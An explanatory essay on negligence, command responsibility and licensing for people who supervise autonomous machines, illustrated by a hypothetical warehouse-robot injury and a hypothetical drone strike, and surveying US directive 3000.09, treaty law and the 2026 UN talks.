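# Standards for human commanders of robots and the duty of care when supervising autonomous machines

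## What supervising a robot involves and what a duty of care asks

Machines that act largely by themselves now carry goods through warehouses, inspect pipelines, drive passengers and fly over battlefields, but people still direct them. Someone decides to put the machine to work, someone watches it or waits for an alert, and an employer writes the instructions and sets the shifts. When the machine injures a person, a court or regulator must decide which of them should be held responsible.

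The law usually handles this through the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people one can foresee harming. This duty developed around people who do things with their own hands, such as driving a cart or mooring a boat. A person who supervises an autonomous machine may spend most of a shift doing nothing visible, so it is much less clear what reasonable care requires of them.

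### The people and organisations around a machine

- The commander has the authority to decide to use a machine, and where and for what purpose. In civilian work the nearest equivalent is often a site manager.
- The operator is the individual who gives the machine its commands directly.
- The supervisor watches a machine that acts by itself, or is on call for it, and has the power to stop or redirect it.
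- The remote assistant answers a driverless vehicle's questions from a distance without steering it.
- The operating company runs the fleet and employs the people who supervise it.
- The manufacturer designs and builds the machine, including the alarms and buttons through which everyone else deals with it.

On a small site, one person may be commander, operator and supervisor within the same hour. Job titles also vary. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021), a comparison of terms for remote work with vehicles, lists "remote dispatcher", "operator" and "remote supervisor" among the names in use. Asking what the person could see and do is therefore safer than relying on their title.

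### Three ways of working

Road transport has the most careful definitions. The British standards body BSI (2023) uses "remote operation" to mean monitoring, assisting or driving a vehicle from beyond line of sight, and the same three categories work for most other robots.

Under direct remote control, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates over a communications link. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows the engineering body SAE, adds that the remote driver has authority to overrule the automated system. This is close to ordinary driving, except that the operator sees the road only through cameras and cannot feel the vehicle move. If the vehicle hits something, the first thing to examine is the operator's commands.

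Watching with power to override is a different kind of work. The machine acts, and the supervisor looks for trouble and takes over when it comes. Hours may pass between interventions, so the job is mostly paying attention. BSI's previous definition of driving covered only performing the driving task itself. Its current one also covers monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if the person never touches a control.

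Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which will bind high-risk systems from late 2027 at the earliest, is an attempt to specify what a human overseer needs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article is more about the overseer's ability than their presence. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay alert to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice over other available evidence.

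A remote assistant, by contrast, is called on only when the machine needs help. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, describes a vehicle that meets a situation beyond its design, enters a minimal risk condition (a safe state, usually a stop) and can request guidance from a person. The person suggests what to do but never takes direct control. BSI likewise excludes driving and urgent safety interventions from remote assistance. The assistant doesn't have to monitor the vehicle for long periods, but has to understand each situation quickly without having seen what led up to it.

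In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that if remote assistants have no safety-critical function, frequent calls to them are a cost problem but not dangerous in themselves. The danger is that a vehicle will misread its surroundings and not call at all, which leaves the assistant no chance to exercise care.

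### A night shift in a warehouse

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal questions. A supervisor works the night shift alone in a warehouse control room, in charge of 20 mobile robots. When a robot's sensor detects an obstacle, the robot stops, sounds an alarm and waits for her to press a button, which both silences the alarm and sets the robot moving again. Since midnight, one robot has stopped eleven times in the same aisle. The first few times, she checked the camera and saw only a strip of loose shrink-wrap. At 3:10 a.m. the alarm sounds again while she is sorting out a jam at the other end of the building, and she presses the button without looking. The robot breaks the leg of a worker who is kneeling in the aisle to pick up a fallen carton.

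Winfield, Winkle and colleagues report in *Robot Accident Investigation* that statistics on robot accidents are surprisingly scarce. They searched the US workplace-safety regulator's records since 1984 and found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, while another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. They also cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, in which inattentive workers and inadequate safeguarding were common causes. Only about a fifth of those accidents happened during undisturbed automatic running, and many happened while somebody was troubleshooting. Most of this evidence concerns fixed industrial robots of an earlier generation, so it tells us little about how often mobile fleets hurt people. But it suggests that the risky moments come when a person is fixing a minor problem.

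### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Lawyers usually divide the claim further, into duty, breach, causation and damage.

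A duty of care is usually easy to establish. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that American courts now treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it. *Understanding the requirements of rules and regulations*, European guidance from the RIMA project, likewise assumes that people who use robots owe reasonable care, but warns that autonomy makes it harder to tell whether the manufacturer, programmer or operator is at fault. The warehouse supervisor can foresee that a robot she releases may hit someone, so she owes a duty to the man in the aisle.

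Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and attention against which a court measures a person's conduct. For ordinary people, the standard is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Under *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a person can fall short by acting or by failing to act, so the supervisor could breach her duty by pressing the button or by leaving the camera unchecked. The standard is objective, so it would not help her to say that she was new. Choi notes that the law holds a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver to the same care on the road. It might help her that she had 20 robots to supervise and a jam elsewhere, because a court would consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in those circumstances.

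Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that a breach makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. Many AI tools look for patterns that no human can see, and their users cannot tell a good answer from a bad one at the time. Driving is easier to oversee, because anyone watching knows that a car should not hit things. The warehouse is similar, since recognising a kneeling man on a screen takes no expertise. The supervisor's difficulty is sustaining attention, which Selbst treats as a separate problem for negligence law because an average person's attention is limited.

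Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. If the supervisor had looked, she would have seen the man and left the robot where it was. If the button had only muted the alarm and the robot would have moved anyway, her failure to look would not have caused the injury unless she could still have stopped the robot. Choi says that the exact manner of injury does not matter if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that AI developers should not escape liability merely because an autonomous system caused harm in a novel way.

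Sometimes several parties fall short at once. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, addressed this in its non-binding 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why English courts could not apply the "material contribution" rule to AI. Under that rule, when several breaches together cause one harm and none was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough that each contributed materially.

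Damage means an actual injury. If the robot had missed the man by a metre, the supervisor would have been just as careless but would owe him no compensation. If the injured man had ignored a barrier, an English court could reduce his compensation for contributory negligence, though Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that this defence never defeats a claim entirely.

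*Operational Agency* (2026) states the general rule that someone with superior skill or knowledge must use care to match. Recognised professions also help define that care. Under the English *Bolam* rule, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided that the practice withstands logical scrutiny. People outside such professions have less protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American ruling against a tugboat that lacked a working radio, although going without one was common practice. A warehouse supervisor belongs to no comparable profession, so if she silenced repeated alarms, she probably could not defend herself by showing that every night shift in the district does the same.

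English law may also consider the earlier decision to use a system. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports the panel's view that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's outputs are likely to be negligent. Where oversight is very hard, courts might accept that people can monitor only so much, or decide that the professional should not have used the system at all.

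### How much care is enough: the Hand test

The best-known attempt to put reasonable care into a formula comes from a case about an absent watchman. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) left the barge's owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The owner's duty, Hand wrote, depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

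B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into his formula, and he allowed for human limits, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

Suppose checking the camera takes the warehouse supervisor two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Suppose also that when this alarm sounds, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person is in the robot's path, and that a serious injury costs $200,000. P × L is then $20, which is more than the burden (B) of $1, so it was negligent not to look. But those two minutes also come out of the time she has for 19 other robots. If leaving the jam alone for that long costs another $25, B rises to $26 and not looking becomes reasonable, so whether she was negligent depends on a staffing decision that somebody else made.

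Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, point out that the formula should compare B with the amount by which the precaution reduces the expected loss. If a look at the camera would catch nine intruders in ten, B should be compared with $18, not the full $20. They also show that one party's negligence can depend on what the other has done. In their example, accidents carry an expected loss of $100. The injurer could remove all of it for $60, and the victim could halve it for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent. If the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so an injurer who doesn't spend the $60 is not negligent. A warehouse company could likewise reason that repairing a faulty sensor isn't worth the money as long as supervisors check every alarm.

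Htin's more basic objection, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, is that when a machine perceives what a person cannot, the burden of checking it approaches infinity and the formula gives no useful answer. Courts may then rely on hindsight and infer carelessness from the accident. This objection goes too far for a camera check, but the $1 covers only the act of looking. It omits the effort of staying motivated to look after eleven false alarms, which nobody has a good way to price.

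### Degrees of fault, and liability without fault

The law treats gross negligence and recklessness as worse than ordinary negligence. *CACI No. 425. "Gross Negligence" Explained* (2025) defines gross negligence as the lack of any care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Gross Negligence*, describes its difference from ordinary negligence as a matter of degree. Under *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), recklessness means that the person knew harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk. Pressing the button once without looking is at most ordinary negligence. Taping it down at the start of the shift would look like gross negligence, and pressing it after seeing the man on the camera would be reckless.

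These grades matter most where civil and criminal liability differ. A claimant seeking compensation in a civil case need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor seeking punishment must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and usually has to show worse conduct. Under California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent*, criminal negligence involves more than ordinary carelessness, inattention or mistaken judgment. The supervisor might well lose a civil claim without having committed a crime.

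Strict liability does not require fault. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for injuries from defective products. HSF Kramer reports the taskforce's view that this covers AI built into a tangible product but probably not stand-alone software. A robot is a tangible product, so on this view the Act covers its built-in AI. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. American law has moved the other way, and Choi observes that most product liability there now depends on reasonableness again.

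An employer can be liable without any fault of its own. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes vicarious liability as liability for another's wrong, typically an employee's. Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer, so the warehouse company can be vicariously liable for the supervisor but not for the robot. Under English law, the company can also be liable under its own duty to provide a safe system of work, which it cannot hand to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's conclusion that an employer is likely to be liable when AI causes a harm the employer had to guard against, even if using the AI was not negligent.

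### Who should answer

The injured man therefore has several possible defendants, and the warehouse case leaves a good deal to argue about:

- Could a person in the supervisor's chair have noticed the man and kept the robot still in time?
- After eleven false alarms, was pressing the button a decision or a reflex?
- Is 20 robots too many for one person when two of them need attention at once?
- Had anyone trained her to treat a repeated alarm as a warning?
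- Who knew about the faulty sensor, and who could have had it repaired?
- Why does one button both silence the alarm and release the robot?
- How careless must she have been before she owes damages or faces a criminal charge?

Existing law gives no single answer. The UK taskforce, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says that much will depend on the machine's autonomy and the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised. In the United States, the American Law Institute's project to draw principles from existing tort law, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, began only in October 2024.

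There are four competing views on who should bear the main responsibility. The first is that it belongs to the commander, who chose to use the machine in that place and for that purpose, much as superiors are held to account under command responsibility in military law. The second is that a trained and licensed person with final authority over the machine should answer for its safety, like the pilot in command of an aircraft. The third is that the operating company is responsible, because it decides how many machines each supervisor watches, for how long and with what training. The fourth is that the designer or manufacturer is responsible, because it decided what the machine does alone and which problems a person has to catch.

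## The view that the military commander answers

Armies have long assigned responsibility by rank. Many people contribute to a strike by an autonomous weapon, including the analyst who studies the area, the operator who launches the weapon and the engineers who wrote its software. The commander decides that the strike is worth making, and can call it off for reasons unrelated to the machine.

The case for holding the commander responsible starts with the law of war. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties: the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Proportionality requires weighing the civilian harm an attacker expects against the military advantage. A drone's software may recognise a rocket launcher, but it can't assess the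 military advantage of destroying it, which depends on the battle plan. The designer never saw that plan, and the operator may know only part of it.

A News also notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. If nobody chooses the individual target, the last human decision is which weapon to send, where, and for how long, and on this view the person who made that decision should be responsible for what follows. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, described the condition for doing so in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), saying that people must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it.

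Deciding before a strike who will answer for it also gives that person a strong reason to ask awkward questions about the weapon. Otherwise, responsibility tends to become unclear. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Don Bacon, who told a 2025 hearing that the Defense Department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

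In a hypothetical strike, a colonel authorises the use of eight loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against rocket launchers in a valley. She limits them to an area three kilometres by two and to 40 minutes of flight. The last surveillance flight, five hours earlier, showed no civilian traffic. After 25 minutes, one drone misidentifies a farm lorry loaded with irrigation pipe as a launcher and kills the four people in it. The operator was watching another drone's camera and had no time to intervene.

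### What Directive 3000.09 asks of commanders

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An unnamed official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the 2023 text "a clarification, not a major change".

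Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen tank, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The colonel's drones are autonomous because no person selected the lorry.

The central rule is that both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target or watch every weapon after launch. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate", as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. American diplomats told a UN expert group in 2018 that they wanted a flexible word because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and missions. The colonel could argue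 that she exercised her judgment when she set the area and the time limit.

A second rule requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). It applies to the colonel as well as the operator. The rule sounds like the civil duty of care, but it is an internal policy that the department enforces through its own discipline, and it gives an injured civilian no right to sue.

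Most of the directive covers what other people must do before the weapon reaches a commander. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The results must give enough confidence that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for further input. The colonel can rely on the limits he set only because of that testing. In the valley, the drones respected both limits and still hit the wrong vehicle, which the directive classes as an "unintended engagement". Its glossary allows for some of these, since it defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

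The controls must also make plain which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. They must show the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment and take appropriate care. The services must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it. But the directive doesn't require them to certify commanders. The colonel may be the only person in the chain whose understanding of the drones nobody has formally checked, which is a problem if she is the one held responsible.

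Senior officials share some of the responsibility. Three of them must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the weapon, its controls and its training allow human judgment. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need, and AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to report waivers to Congress. If the colonel received the drones with poor training material, the officials who approved them are also partly responsible.

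### A directive under revision

The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on about 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum also holds commanders "responsible and accountable", but that clause concerns civil liberties and privacy and doesn't mention the use of force.

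Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July, while the update was still pending, that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress has been trying to define a different term, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang describes a draft defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that spells it out. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to choose targets. Those records would matter to the colonel, because without them an investigator could hardly tell whether the mistake lay in her intelligence or in the drone's software. The draft isn't law, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

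Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing them. Their chapter about the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates the action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official described current practice. But if a commander only monitors the system, it is harder to say that she made the decision she would answer for.

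### The British and NATO wording

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-study website, compares the American wording with that of allies. The November 2024 version of Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". Wider British defence policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

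The differences are small but could matter in the valley. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and none afterwards. The word "oversight" suggests that somebody is still paying attention in the 25th minute, but doesn't by itself settle whether that person must be able to stop the drone. NATO's wording comes closest to the view that the commander answers, because it requires a responsible human, but it doesn't specify which one. None of the formulas sets a numerical limit on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may search.

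### Command responsibility from Manila to Rome

These policies set out what commanders should do beforehand. After civilians die, prosecutors may turn to the older doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Courts and treaties have changed its mental element (the state of mind a prosecutor must prove) several times since 1945.

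The modern doctrine begins with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. His troops killed civilians there in enormous numbers, especially in Manila in February 1945. Later that year, an American military commission tried him on a charge that he had unlawfully disregarded his duty to control his troops. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known of them. His lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications and that he could not have known about the killings or stopped them. The commission convicted him in December. The US Supreme Court voted six to two against overturning the result, and the army hanged him in February 1946.

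Lawyers still disagree about what the commission thought Yamashita knew. Its opinion stressed how widespread the crimes were, which suggests it inferred that he knew about them, but it formally found only that he had failed to provide effective control. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that the United States was punishing Yamashita for disorganisation that its own forces had caused. On the harshest reading, a commander's knowledge is irrelevant, and she is responsible for what her forces do even after she loses radio contact with them.

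Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, has a narrower test. Article 87 obliges states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control, and ensure that their troops know the rules. Article 86 makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and they didn't take all feasible measures within their power. In the *Čelebići* case in 2001, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied similar wording and held that a superior isn't criminally liable merely for failing to look for such information. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

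Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable if he or she knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that his or her forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly, and the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them for prosecution. The standard is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as the head of a contractor that flies drones for an army, because the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

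Suppose human soldiers under the colonel had deliberately attacked farm lorries twice before. If reports of the attacks had reached her desk, she would have had information and could be liable under either treaty. If the reports had stayed in a company office and she had never asked, she would probably escape liability under Article 86 but might not under Article 28.

In 2016, the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, for crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a remote commander could do. A commander whose drones are hundreds of kilometres away could make the same argument, although software that can ground a whole fleet at once might weaken it.

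### The objection that a machine cannot commit a crime

All these tests assume a human wrongdoer under the commander. There was none in the valley, because the operator did not intend to harm the lorry's occupants and the drone had no intentions. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on accountability for autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes this its central point. It argues that a robot commits no crime because it has no guilty mind, so its commander has not failed to prevent one. The duty to punish makes even less sense when the wrongdoer is a machine. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

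This reading of the treaties is hard to fault. Article 86 refers to a breach by a subordinate and Article 28 to crimes by "forces", and both presuppose people who can obey or break the law. A court could treat the drone as a subordinate, but criminal judges are wary of convicting people by analogy, and the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime that way. The doctrine still applies when a person misuses a machine. If the operator had deliberately set the drones to attack farm vehicles, and the colonel had known and let it happen, she would be liable.

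The best reply is that the colonel can be held responsible even if no subordinate is guilty, because the attack was her own. On this argument, a drone is a weapon, and a commander who orders its use has the same responsibility as if she had ordered artillery fire. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The practical questions are then whether the colonel could have ordered another surveillance flight instead of relying on one that was five hours old, left the road out of the search area, or required the drones to get approval before striking a vehicle on it.

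This reply establishes a duty more easily than criminal liability, because a failure to take precautions breaches the law of war but isn't automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the colonel meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully", which the Red Cross's 1987 commentary and the Yugoslavia tribunal both interpreted as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The colonel would be reckless if she knew that the drones confused farm lorries with launchers and sent them anyway. If she never asked how well they told the two apart, she would be negligent and probably not liable under international criminal law.

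National military law can punish lower degrees of fault. American courts-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty through neglect, and of negligent homicide on simple negligence. A prosecutor could cite the directive's "appropriate care" as evidence of the colonel's duty. The penalties are lighter than for a war crime, and victims can't rely on a prosecution, because the decision rests with the military that ordered the strike, which may have reasons to protect the weapon's reputation.

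A third reply is to hold the state liable instead of the person. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates their rules must pay compensation and is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

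Collecting compensation is harder. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. American courts dismissed the relatives' lawsuits against the government and the system's makers, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian families $61.8 million without admitting liability. State liability can compensate victims, but it does little to support the claim that the commander should be held responsible. The argument for it resembles the civilian argument for holding the operating company responsible.

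The objection therefore defeats command responsibility in its strict sense, but the commander can still be held liable for her own decisions. The extent of that liability depends on what she knew about the machine. A commander who relied in good faith on a poor briefing will usually escape punishment, and most lawyers would think that fair, but the inquiry then turns to whoever wrote the briefing.

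### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners think this argument should start with whether anyone could control the weapon, before turning to who answers for it. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 for the demand that people have enough knowledge of a weapon, enough time and enough power over it to be responsible for its effects. If the colonel couldn't predict what the drones would attack and nobody could stop them, punishing her is unfair and won't prevent the next mistake.

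Some experts treat this phrase and the American one as near equivalents. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that either requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. In practice, though, the campaigners' version would rule out some weapons entirely. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. The limits it proposed in 2021 cover the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It also suggested keeping such weapons away from places where civilians are present and ensuring that people can supervise them and step in.

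Those limits would have made the colonel's case much simpler. She set an area and a time, and rocket launchers are military by nature. But the valley had a road that farmers used, and five-hour-old pictures were weak evidence that it was empty. If a rule had restricted these drones to places without civilians, her fault would clearly have been the decision to use them there. Strict limits on weapons can therefore strengthen the case against a commander, because they set a definite rule for judging what the commander did.

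Supporters of the flexible American wording reply that no fixed level of control suits both a missile-defence battery with seconds to react and a drone that searches for an hour. They can add that a person's approval may be of little use, a doubt raised by the use of both the American Patriot air-defence system and Lavender, the Israeli military's target-listing program. The reply is persuasive against requiring a human to approve every shot. It is less persuasive against limits on area and time, because the directive itself calls for commanders to set such limits and for weapons to stay within them.

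### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments argued over these positions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, a joint statement by 42 states, cited in The Cove, told the convention's expert group that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. According to A News, the group later reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

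The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the countries that proposed negotiating rules against machines killing without human control or accountability. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

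The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. So until at least 2028, national policy and the existing law of war will mostly determine what a commander must know and control.

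### How the Pentagon applies its own principles

If the commander is to answer, other people have to supply her with a weapon they have tested and an honest account of its limits. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a rare look at that work. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

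- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, which date from a 2021 memo.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first figure isn't damning, since testing is meant to find risks. The last is more worrying. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before the department fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, because a change in surroundings or incoming data can make a tested weapon unreliable. But some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Ten officials' accounts of their own projects also can't show how common these problems are across 300 projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets are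 in a memo and aren't binding in the way a department instruction would be.

The staffing findings don't depend on that small survey. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that gap.

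The GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had made neither change by 22 October, according to KJZZ. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations handle which duties in AI collaboration. Daniels warned that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach troops, who will decide when to use AI, how it works.

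The Pentagon is also planning a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching an initial capability by 1 October. The memo also sets a date of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields, which could in time produce officers who know these weapons well.

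The command is still a proposal. The president can create it, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that its commander would need Senate confirmation and that the budget and purchasing authority the Pentagon wants may require legislation. Support in Congress looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

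The Senate committee's draft bill proposes a similar command, which could split responsibility. According to Liang, the command would handle joint training and doctrine but use its forces through other combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. One general would then be responsible for how well the drone crews understood their machines, and another for the order to attack. An inquiry into the attack on the lorry would have to decide which of them, if either, should have known that the drones could mistake irrigation pipe for rockets.

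## The view that a licensed individual should answer

On this view, whoever supervises a driverless bus or an uncrewed ship should hold a licence and be the first to answer when it hurts someone. Civil aviation and shipping already require a licence. A government examines the person in charge, then gives them final authority over the aircraft or ship and holds them responsible for its safety. American commanders, by contrast, need no certification to deploy an autonomous weapon.

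Unlike a negligence claim, licensing can work before anyone is hurt. If the warehouse robot had narrowly missed the kneeling man, a licensing regulator could still have suspended the supervisor's licence. It could also have kept her out of the control room in the first place if she couldn't explain to an examiner why a robot might stop eleven times in one aisle.

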